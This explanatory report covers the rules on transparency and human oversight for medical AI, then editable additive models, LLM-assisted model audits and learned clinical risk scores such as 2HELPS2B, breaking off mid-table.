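### People who can oversee and override

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

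Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A broader duty originally required organizations that use AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development.

Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve every output. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Surgeons could still accept nearly everything a system suggests, even if the vendor provides an override button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias.

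### The right to an explanation in Article 86

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, anyone subject to a decision that a deployer bases on certain high-risk AI systems can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

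But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which does not include medical devices as such. The main medical uses it lists are emergency triage, the handling of emergency calls, public authorities' decisions about eligibility for health services, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance. A patient whom triage software gave low priority could use Article 86, but Ruth could not, because her alert is high-risk only as a medical device. The Act's separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them also covers only Annex III systems.

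A person entitled to an explanation under Article 86 may not learn how the model works. The hospital could explain that the software suggested a low priority because of normal blood pressure and mild pain, and that a nurse agreed. It would not have to show how the model weighed the two findings. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that an explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. A list of inputs that doesn't show which ones mattered would not meet that standard.

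### The new dates

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. The duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

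The amendment left Article 86 under the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026. But the rules that make an Annex III system high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so patients may be unable to use the right before then.

If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a model in the EU before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model afterward without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The 2024 text set a final deadline of August 2, 2030, for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. The exemption spares vendors from redesigning products already in use, but it also gives them a reason not to improve a model. Epic's second sepsis model was much more accurate than its first, but a European vendor in the same position might delay the replacement because the new model would have to meet all the new duties.

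### Overlap with the device regulations

A maker of medical AI must comply with the AI Act and the device regulations, both of which require risk management, technical documentation and a quality system. The EU already let companies combine much of this work, and the 2026 amendment adds a way to remove duplicate duties. Where device law protects health, safety or fundamental rights equally well, the Commission can limit the matching AI Act requirement through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. By August 1, 2027, the Commission must also publish guidelines on combining the two sets of duties.

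Parliament had wanted to go much further and move all the product laws, including those on medical devices, from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by Section B, whose own laws are supposed to incorporate its requirements eventually. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, recorded in April that there was no support among them for such a radical change. The final compromise moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, responded that the revision of the device regulations was now critical to addressing its remaining concerns.

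That revision, which the Commission had proposed in December 2025, would move medical devices to Section B after all. It would also put some software in a lower risk class, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). Software that dropped to class I would no longer need a notified body, and so would no longer be high-risk.

The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3, 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* on the Romanian news site Calea Europeană. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements for medical AI and have the Commission write tailored rules through delegated acts. It also wants rules on documentation and human oversight for health institutions that use high-risk devices. The full Parliament is due to vote at its December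 14 to 17 session, and negotiations with the Council can begin after that.

On the day of the committee's vote, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organizations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable. If the proposal passes, the Commission will have to decide how much of Articles 13 and 14 to carry over into device law, so it is not yet clear what hospitals will be told. With the move, patients could also lose their right under Article 86 when a triage tool is itself a medical device, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B.

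### Decisions made without a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not software counts as AI or as a medical device. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. For decisions that use health data, exceptions are allowed only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. Article 15 entitles people who are subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

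The Court of Justice explained what this means in a credit case in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, if a hospital's software automatically rejected a referral for surgery, the hospital might explain that it would have accepted the patient if their body mass index had been lower.

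The ruling doesn't prescribe a type of model either. But its words "actually applied" come closer to requiring faithful explanations than anything in the AI Act, the FDA's guidance or the AMA's policy, since an added explanation that misdescribed the model would not meet the Court's standard. The ruling also limits trade secrecy. A company that considers its method a secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

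Article 22 does not apply to a decision that a clinician really makes. Guidelines from EU data-protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. Ruth's surgeon meets this standard when she examines the wound and decides whether to start antibiotics, but a doctor who approved hundreds of automated refusals a day without opening the charts would not. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that nearly always follows a vendor's risk score.

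AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms in society, interprets Article 86 as applying only where the GDPR doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. On this reading, a patient could rely on the GDPR if triage software decided alone, and on Article 86 if a nurse decided with its help. Neither right covers most diagnosis and treatment, where a clinician decides with the help of a medical device. In those cases, the patient has to rely on the doctor's ordinary duty to explain the care, and the doctor can pass on only what the vendor disclosed about the device.

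### Principles from regulators and the World Health Organization

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint, non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles address a wider audience than Article 13, including patients, purchasers and administrators as well as clinicians. Under them, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance, known biases and limits, and its logic "when available". Manufacturers should also provide each item when it is useful, for example by notifying users of an update or showing a warning at a risky step in the work.

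The UK does not apply the EU's AI Act. Great Britain's device rules still derive from older EU directives and put much software in the lowest class. Makers certify software in this class themselves. The MHRA has planned since 2022 to move more software into higher classes, whereas the European Commission now wants to move some into lower ones. The MHRA's plans also include Project Glass Box, a program of guidance on interpretability. In September 2025, the agency set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework, with its advice due in 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 bases its rules for automated decisions on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" and keeps stricter limits where health data are used.

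In its 2021 guidance, the World Health Organization (WHO) made transparency and explainability one of six principles for health AI. It asks developers to publish or document enough information for public discussion before a system is designed or deployed. AI should be explainable "to the extent possible" and in terms suited to the listener. WHO acknowledges that a more explainable system may be less accurate, so the guidance does not rule out opaque models. WHO's 2023 advice to regulators puts more weight on documentation and validation throughout a product's life, which regulators can check even when nobody can interpret the model.

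The table sets out the position as of December 5, 2026.

| Regime | Who must be told | What | When | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical device law | Users; notified bodies from class IIa upward | Users: purpose, performance and risks. Notified bodies: technical file and clinical evidence | Users: with the device. Notified bodies: before sale | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Hospitals and the staff who oversee the system | How to interpret and override outputs; accuracy and limits | With the system, from August 2, 2028, for medical devices | Yes, but the device revision may replace these duties |
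| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions in areas such as emergency triage, public eligibility for care and health insurance | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, probably from December 2, 2027 | Yes |
| GDPR | People subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects | The logic actually applied and the likely consequences | When data are collected, and on request | Yes |
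| US, Canadian and UK joint principles | Clinicians, patients, purchasers and others | Use, development, performance, limits and, when available, logic | Throughout the product's life | No |
| UK device rules | Users | Purpose, performance and risks | With the device | Yes; the planned AI framework is not yet law |
| WHO guidance | Regulators, users and the public | Documentation, validation and an explanation as far as possible | Before design or deployment, then throughout use | No |

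## Additive models that clinicians can read and edit

Rules in the United States and Europe let developers use models that nobody can read, and many do so for accuracy. The pneumonia team of the 1990s gave up some accuracy when it chose logistic regression over neural networks. Generalized additive models can avoid much of that loss. They replace the straight lines of logistic regression with curves, one for each finding, and a doctor can check each curve separately and redraw it if it is wrong.

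### One curve for each finding

A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up a patient's risk on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of death = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

Here β0 is a baseline that is the same for everyone, and x1 to xp are the patient's findings, such as age and temperature. Each f is a curve that gives the amount to add for any value of its finding. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Unlike a straight line, a curve that bends can show that very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous.

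A GA2M is a GAM with extra terms for some pairs of findings:

log-odds of death = β0 + the sum of all fi(xi) + the sum of the chosen fij(xi, xj)

A pair term shows how the risk linked to one finding depends on another, which separate curves for the two findings cannot express. People can read it as a heat map, with one finding along each axis and color showing the risk. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest in the youngest, probably because childhood cancers differ from cancers in later life.

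The usual version today is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (*InterpretML*, 2019) released in Microsoft's free software package of the same name. It stores each curve as a table of steps. To make a prediction, the software looks up one number per term and adds them, according to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*. A chart of those numbers is a faithful explanation because it shows exactly what the model added.

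### Working out one patient's risk

Suppose Omar, who is 45 and has asthma, comes to an emergency department with pneumonia. The hospital's model uses the invented values below, and its other terms cancel out for him. For simplicity, a patient without asthma gets 0 for the asthma term.

| Term | Omar's finding | Added log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −2.20 |
| Age | 45 | −0.27 |
| Breathing rate | 24 | −0.15 |
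| Blood urea nitrogen | Not measured | −0.20 |
| Temperature | 40.2 °C | +0.15 |
| Asthma | Yes | −0.39 |
| Age and breathing rate as a pair | 45 and 24 | +0.05 |
| Total | | −3.01 |

The baseline alone corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death. Omar's odds are e to the power of −3.01, or 0.049, so his risk is 0.049/1.049 = 4.7 percent. If the hospital treats patients whose risk is below 5 percent at home, the recommendation is to send him home.

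Anyone who reads the table can see that asthma lowered his predicted risk more than anything else did, and that the model also lowered it because of a kidney test that nobody ordered.

### How software fits the curves

*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes the fitting procedure, which is the same for pneumonia as for car accidents. The software first divides each finding into narrow ranges and gives every patient the same predicted risk of death. It then subtracts that prediction from each patient's outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) to get a residual. If the starting prediction is 10 percent, the residual is 0.9 for a patient who died and −0.1 for one who survived.

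Next, the software fits a small decision tree that uses only one finding to the residuals. For age, the tree might split the patients at 67. If 13 percent of the older patients died and 4 percent of the younger ones, their average residuals are +0.03 and −0.06, so the software raises the age curve slightly above 67 and lowers it slightly below. It recalculates the residuals, does the same for breathing rate, and works through the other findings before returning to age. This is called boosting because each new tree corrects some of the error that the earlier trees left. After thousands of rounds, the trees for age add up to a curve made of many small steps.

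The corrections have to be small so that the order of the findings doesn't matter. If the software started with age and made a large correction, the age curve would absorb part of the effect of findings that are correlated with age, such as the number of other diseases.

The software also repeats the whole procedure on random resamples of the patients and averages the results. According to *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023), averaging makes the curves smoother and more accurate, and the spread between repeats gives an error band around each curve.

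The software searches for pairs of findings after it has fitted a curve for each single finding. In a tutorial, Caruana (2020) describes freezing those curves and calculating what they leave unexplained (the residuals). A quick method called FAST then ranks all possible pairs by how well they match the residuals, and the software fits only the top few by boosting. The 46 findings in the pneumonia data form 1,035 possible pairs, and the 2015 model used 10 of them.

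Since February 2024, the software's default settings have made it take most of its fitting steps on whichever finding currently helps most, and smooth the curves early in the fitting. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, this can improve accuracy but may change the curves. A hospital that refits its model after a software update should therefore read the curves again.

### The 2015 study

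Caruana and colleagues reused the 1990s pneumonia project's data on 14,199 patients and 46 findings, with the same split into training and test patients. On the test patients, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees and are hard to read. Without the pair terms, the additive model had an AUC of 0.854.

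The study gave no margins of error for these figures, and only about 470 of the test patients died, so the GA2M and the random forest are best regarded as tied. Even a tie is evidence against the 1990s team's assumption that it had to sacrifice accuracy to get a model it could read. The team's neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, and the GA2M made up most of that gap.

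Most of the improvement came from the shapes of the curves. Medical experts had divided each continuous variable into ranges for the logistic regression, including ten for age, such as 69–72 and 73–75. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The method also worked on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The team trained the models on 195,901 patients with 3,956 findings each and tested them on another 100,823. The GA2M's AUC was 0.783, essentially the same as the 0.784 of boosted trees, which are too complex for people to read. Random forests scored 0.767 and logistic regression 0.752.

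Liu and Yang (2026) found a similar result in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained four kinds of model on stroke patients from an international trial and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. For predicting death within six months, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.794, compared with 0.792 for boosted trees and 0.789 for a neural network. Logistic regression also scored 0.794, but it included curves for three findings and two pairwise interaction terms, so it was itself a small additive model.

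### What the curves exposed

The pneumonia model had learned misleading patterns for asthma and chest pain, and it also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with lung disease or chest pain, like those with asthma, got earlier and more aggressive care. They recommended investigating this before removing the terms, since the curves alone cannot show why the patients survived.

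The heart rate curve showed a problem with the data. It was high at both ends, as a doctor would expect, but nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, where no patient had a recorded rate. For 91 percent of patients the database had a zero, which, as with the blood tests, could mean either normal or not measured. The test data had the same zeros, so the problem did not show up in the AUC. But if a hospital connected this model to a modern record system, most patients would have a recorded rate in that range, such as 70 or 90, and the model would score them using a part of the curve that was not based on any patients.

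Other details were harder to interpret. Risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86, and fell after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the jump at 67 could reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the jump at 86 could reflect doctors treating people over 85 differently. They thought the fall after 100 was probably not real, because very few patients were that old.

### Editing the asthma term

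Omar's doctor can correct the model by changing one number. Setting the asthma term to zero raises his total from −3.01 to −2.62 and his predicted risk from 4.7 to 6.8 percent. This is above the 5 percent threshold, so the model now recommends admitting him. The other terms stay the same, and so do the predictions for patients without asthma.

Zero may still be too low. The −0.39 comes from the invented hospital records used earlier to explain confounding by treatment. In those records, the right value for deciding whom to send home was +1.24, which gives Omar a total of −1.38 and a risk of 20 percent.

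Both edits make the advice safer but make the model score worse on the old data. For example, a model that uses only asthma, tested on the patients in those invented records, has an AUC of 0.55 as fitted, with asthmatics given the lower risk. Setting the asthma term to zero gives everyone the same prediction and an AUC of 0.50. Setting it to +1.24 ranks asthmatics as higher risk than the others and lowers the AUC to 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

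The +1.24 version also predicts about 284 deaths among the 1,000 asthmatics, which is nearly four times the 72 in the records but close to the 300 who would have died without intensive care. The edit therefore lowers the test score, and a developer who rejected every edit that did so would keep the dangerous version.

In a full model with dozens of findings, the drop would be much smaller, because asthma is only one of them and few pneumonia patients have it. A real hospital would also have more trouble finding the right value, because its records may not show who would have died without treatment. An expert would then have to choose between a cautious value of zero and an educated guess.

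### GAM Changer

Previously, only someone who could write code could change a term. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free tool that displays the curves in a web browser. Users can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, or make it rise or fall steadily. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which patients the edit affects.

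A physician on the team used the tool on a model built from the records of 26,564 children to predict which children will get treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped slightly at temperatures between about 39.4 and 40 °C. The team suspected doctors had waited to see whether these children responded to fever medicine, and so treated them too late for the treatment to count in the model. The physician flattened the dip because it could lead doctors to believe these children were healthier than they were. The physician also smoothed out several small dips at slightly higher temperatures, reasoning that a temperature in one of them could keep the alert from firing and a child could die as a result.

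Some edits required more judgment. Risk should rise with breathing rate once the rate is above normal, but the curve wobbled. Replacing it with a straight line would have removed the wobble, but also a plateau at moderately high rates. The physician wanted to keep the plateau because these rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need sepsis treatment. So the team chose a tool that makes the smallest changes needed for a steadily rising curve.

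The physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though many of the readings were probably errors, because a false alarm seemed better than a missed case. But the team notes that the opposite edit might be better for the same curve in prostate cancer screening, where false positives do more harm.

The team also edited the 2015 pneumonia model, removing the asthma effect and raising the risk for people over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. The age edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 because the edited model wrongly predicted death for two survivors among the 5,000 patients that the tool used for checking. The tool also showed that the edit affected women disproportionately, since they live longer.

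It is still unknown whether such edits help patients. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there, but the paper reports no results from patient care. In its user study, seven data scientists who already worked with additive models spent an hour editing a model of loan defaults, not a clinical one. They gave the tool an average of 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top score for enjoyment. They had volunteered through the underlying software's message board, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most users would be.

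The seven participants disagreed about what to edit. One curve gave people with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying a loan. Five participants thought this made sense, because such people have little experience with credit. Two of those five raised the curve anyway, one because other parts of the model already accounted for experience and the other because a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another participant refused to change it without asking a finance expert. Doctors could easily disagree in the same way about a dip in a model's temperature curve.

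### Thousands of curves

A committee can read the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon, but the readmission model has 4,456 terms, which would take about 74 hours to read at one minute each.

Caruana and colleagues suggest reading the terms in order of importance, which works well for a single patient. One patient with a 93 percent predicted risk of readmission had received large doses of several cancer drugs, immune-suppressing drugs and a drug for nausea. The six largest terms were all for drugs like these, and together they more than quadrupled the odds of readmission. A doctor could see at once that the patient's cancer was probably not responding to treatment.

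Sorting terms is less reliable for finding faults, because a term that matters to very few patients ranks low on most measures. Pregnancy, the pneumonia team's example of a possible hidden danger, could be near the bottom of the list. Sorting by the largest effect a term can have on any patient, one of the measures Caruana and colleagues propose, would help.

Language models can do some of this reading. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the pneumonia curves one at a time as lists of numbers. GPT-4 flagged albumin values below zero, which are impossible. It also flagged a drop in predicted risk at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, and suggested either aggressive treatment or a shortage of such patients as the cause. The paper does not test any repairs to the model.

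Lengerich and colleagues also report a wrong answer from GPT-4 as correct. Asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 converted the age curve's value of 0.29 directly into a probability and answered 57.2 percent, which leaves out the baseline. With a baseline that matches the 11 percent of patients who died, the risk is about 14 percent. An older model, GPT-3.5, did worse. When the team asked it for surprises in a pneumonia model without supplying the model, it invented five.

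*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) measured how well GPT-4 read curves. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, recognized 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell, and found the largest jump in 27 of 31. To check that GPT-4 was not just repeating facts from its training data, the team reversed the effect of sex in a model of survival on the *Titanic*. GPT-4 correctly reported that men were more likely to survive in this model and described the result as counterintuitive.

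Language models have improved greatly since then, and they may no longer need the curves to find a model's flaws. Liu and Yang planted a flaw in each of 24 copies of their stroke models, for example by reversing the effect of an irregular heartbeat. They had GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, audit each copy three times. It could submit invented patients and receive the predictions, but it couldn't inspect the inside of the model. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and it did as well on neural networks and boosted trees as on explainable boosting machines.

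This weakens the claim that people need a readable model to find its faults. With such an auditor, the pneumonia team could have checked its neural networks for something like the asthma pattern. But the test was easier than real life. The prompt listed the three kinds of flaw, and the flaws were large. A simple program written to look for those three kinds found all 24, while GPT-6 Astra missed one, the smallest reversal.

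The audits also produced many false leads. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 22.5 problems for each explainable boosting machine, mostly small steps in the curves. Across all the models, 60 percent of the problems that could be checked failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these were real but too small to matter, but 15 percent of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. When GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, though, it nearly always listed it first.

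Liu and Yang did not test repairs, where a readable model has a clearer advantage. In a neural network, the effect of asthma can vary with any combination of other findings, so adding 0.39 to the output for every patient with asthma would be too large a correction for some and too small for others. In an additive model, the effect is the same for everyone unless a pair term includes asthma, and a developer can check the list of pair terms.

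### Effects that are spread over several curves

Removing an effect from the model can require editing several related terms. Another patient in the readmission study had been in hospital 40 times, including 19 times in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. The model has a separate curve for each of these counts, and they added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log-odds. Many of the stays were counted more than once, and someone who deleted only one of the curves would leave most of the effect in place.

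The same could happen with asthma. The pneumonia data also record wheezing, which is common in people with asthma. Suppose the model had divided Omar's −0.39 into −0.20 for asthma and −0.19 for wheezing. Deleting the asthma term would remove only about half of the false protection, and clinicians might overlook the wheezing curve because it looks harmless.

Deleting asthma from the data and refitting the model could make this worse, because the wheezing curve could take over the rest of the effect. According to InterpretML, requiring a curve to rise or fall during fitting carries a similar risk. A related finding may absorb the effect and hide the problem, so it is usually better to fit the model first and correct the curve afterward. This correction does not change any pair terms that include the finding.

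### Edits that are wrong

An expert's edit can also remove a real pattern. The fall in risk after age 100 may be due to chance in a small sample, but Caruana and colleagues note that people who live that long may also be unusually robust. If so, removing the fall makes the model overstate their risk. Physicians on the GAM Changer team preferred that error to denying care to the very old. But overstating risk can also cause harm, because hospitals expose patients to infections and people learn to ignore alerts that fire too often.

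The error bands give an editor only a rough guide to whether a bump in a curve is real. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, point out that the usual resampling method has only an informal justification. They derive confidence intervals for each curve from a modified fitting procedure that averages the trees instead of adding them. Their proofs assume that the outcome is a sum of separate curves plus random noise, which may not be true of patients.

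New data can also show whether a strange pattern is a fluke. From the eight stroke models without planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that did not match established medical knowledge. Only 11 percent held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs. After Liu and Yang discarded those that the training data did not support, 33 percent of the rest held up. So most surprising details are probably noise, and an editor who smooths them away will usually be right.

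But this test would not have caught the asthma error, because that pattern persists as long as hospitals treat asthmatics urgently. New data from the same kind of care can separate real patterns from flukes, but someone has to know how doctors treated the patients to decide whether a real pattern is safe to act on.

For the same reason, a curve does not show what would happen if a doctor changed the finding. In the pneumonia model, a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least one point to the log-odds of death. A drug that lowered the fever to 38 °C would remove that point and cut the predicted odds of death by more than half, even if it did nothing to the infection. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves as causes, but the warning is easy to forget because a smooth curve labeled "temperature" looks like the effect of temperature.

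### Checking an edit before it reaches patients

Hospitals can guard against some of these errors by recording every edit. GAM Changer saves a copy of the model after each change, with the time, an identifier and a note on the reason. Users can undo any edit, and they must review and confirm all of them before saving the final model. Brigham and Women's Hospital had no such record when someone accidentally disabled its lead-testing reminder. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a log does not prevent harmful or even malicious edits, and they call for guidelines on when and how to edit.

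The log also helps when the hospital refits its model. The new records will again include well-treated asthmatics, so the new model will have the same dip, and someone has to know to correct it again.

An edited model needs a new validation. An overall score on old records is the wrong test of the edit, as the asthma example shows, although a large drop probably means that someone changed more than they intended. It is better to list every patient whose recommendation changed and have a clinician who did not make the edit review a sample of those patients' charts. If the records include similar patients who did not get the treatment in question, the developer can compare the edited predictions with those patients' outcomes. The hospital can then run the model silently on current patients, as Denver Health did with its drug alerts, to count how many more people it would flag.

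After that, only use in practice can show whether the edit was right. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that developers should clean up a model before deploying it, then document how often it raises false alarms, misses cases and makes a difference, much as they would for a new drug. He also said that many clinicians never want to look at the model and prefer a red, yellow or green signal. Omar's doctor may never see the asthma curve, so Omar's safety depends on the few people who read it before the hospital started using the model.

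## Short scoring systems learned from data

Clinicians can check a score with five or six items at the bedside, but few will read the 56 terms of an additive pneumonia model. Panels of experts have long chosen the items and points for such short scores, but an algorithm can choose them from patient records instead. The best-documented clinical example of a score learned this way is 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients.

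### The problem the algorithm solves

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, treat the design of a score as an optimization problem. Each patient i has findings x_i and an outcome y_i, which is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. A patient's total s(x_i) is a baseline plus the points for every finding the patient has. The total is on the log-odds scale, so the risk is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The algorithm looks for the points that minimize

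(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i · s(x_i))) + C0 × (number of items used)

where every item's points must be a whole number, for example from −5 to 5.

The sum is the logistic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. A patient who had the event adds 0.11 to the sum if the predicted risk was 90 percent, and 2.30 if it was 10 percent. C0 is the penalty for each extra item, so the algorithm includes another item only if that lowers the average loss by more than C0.

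Experts can add conditions, such as limiting the score to six items, allowing at most three cut-offs for age, or forbidding negative points for a known danger. The pneumonia team could have forbidden negative points for asthma, though the score could still have subtracted points for wheezing instead, as can happen in an additive model.

Requiring whole-number points makes these scores hard to learn from data. With 87 possible findings and points from −5 to 5, there are about 500 trillion different six-item scores, not counting the choice of baseline.

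### How rounding can spoil a score

The usual shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Suppose a regression for falls in hospital has a baseline of −2.2 and adds 1.45 for a previous fall and 0.45 each for confusion, unsteady walking and sedatives. The table compares the regression's predictions with those of three scores made from it.

| Patient | Regression | Points 1, 0, 0, 0 | Points 5, 2, 2, 2 | Points 3, 1, 1, 1, total divided by 2.2 |
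|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four findings | 10% | 12% | 0.03% | 9% |
| Previous fall only | 32% | 27% | 5% | 29% |
| The other three findings | 30% | 12% | 12% | 29% |
| All four | 65% | 27% | 95% | 61% |

Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number gives 1, 0, 0, 0, so a confused, unsteady patient on sedatives gets the same score as someone with no risk factors. Scaling the weights so that the largest is 5 keeps all four findings, but it exaggerates the differences between patients and puts the two middle ones in the wrong order. The last score comes from multiplying the weights by 2.2 before rounding, then dividing the total by 2.2 before converting it to a risk. Clinicians look up the risk in a printed table, so they never see the division.

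Ustun and Rudin tested such shortcuts on six public datasets, with at most five items per score. On a telemarketing dataset, plain rounding removed every item and gave all customers the same prediction. On the only medical dataset, which covered 961 breast lesions, the rounded scores ranked patients about as well as the score from an exact search, with AUCs of 0.832 to 0.846 compared with 0.843. But rounding distorted the predicted risks, which matters if a hospital acts on a threshold such as 5 percent. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, was 8.5 to 16.2 percentage points for the rounded scores, compared with 5.0 for the exact search. Ustun and Rudin acknowledge that developers also use judgment when they round, which these tests did not imitate.

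Researchers still build scores by rounding regression weights. *Pre-AF 13* (2026) describes a bedside score for atrial fibrillation whose developers divided nine weights by the smallest one and rounded the results. Staff can use the score on paper, but every item's points depend on the smallest weight. For example, a finding with a weight of 1.6 gets 8 points if the smallest weight is 0.2, but only 4 if new data raise that weight to 0.4. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) avoids the conversion by building the score directly from decision rules.

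### Exact search and fast search

Ustun and Rudin's program, RiskSLIM, finds the best score without trying them all. It divides the possible scores into groups and calculates a lower limit on the loss in each group. To do this quickly, it replaces the curved loss function with straight-line approximations that never lie above it. If a group's limit is higher than the loss of a score already found, the program discards the whole group. When no groups are left, no score that meets the conditions can fit the training records better than the best one found.

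Sometimes the search takes too long to prove that a score is optimal. With a limit of 20 minutes per dataset, RiskSLIM proved this for two of the six datasets, including the one on breast lesions. For a dataset of spam e-mails, it could show only that the lowest possible objective value was at most 28 percent below the one it had found.

The proof of optimality also covers only how well the scoring system fits the records. Without a constraint on asthma, an exact search on the pneumonia data could give asthma a negative score and prove that this was optimal.

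*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) is faster but does not guarantee that no better score exists. It builds a regression one finding at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each size. It then collects alternatives that use different findings and have a loss at most 30 percent above the best. For each one it tries 20 multipliers, like the 2.2 in the falls example, and rounds the weights one after another according to the effect on the loss. This takes minutes on a laptop and produces a collection of scores. There is a proven limit on how much the rounding can add to the loss.

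Newer methods change what is optimized. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) builds on RiskSLIM but optimizes the value of the resulting decisions, so needless treatment counts against a score. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025) chooses the points together with the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk.

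### 2HELPS2B

Many seizures in critically ill patients cause no visible movement. Doctors can detect them only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Continuous monitoring is expensive and needs specialists to read the recordings, so hospitals want to know which patients can safely stop being monitored. A group of neurologists had the data for a score but got stuck using traditional methods, one of them recalls in Duke University's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, so they turned to Rudin and Ustun.

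*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) presented 2HELPS2B, a score that RiskSLIM learned from 5,427 recordings made at 41 hospitals, with 87 variables for each recording. The neurologists allowed at most six items and required the sign of each item's points to agree with medical knowledge. The score's name is a memory aid for its items.

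| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating EEG pattern faster than 2 hertz (2H) | 1 |
| Isolated epileptiform spikes or sharp waves (E) | 1 |
| Repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently (L) | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of those patterns (P) | 1 |
| A previous seizure, known or suspected (S) | 1 |
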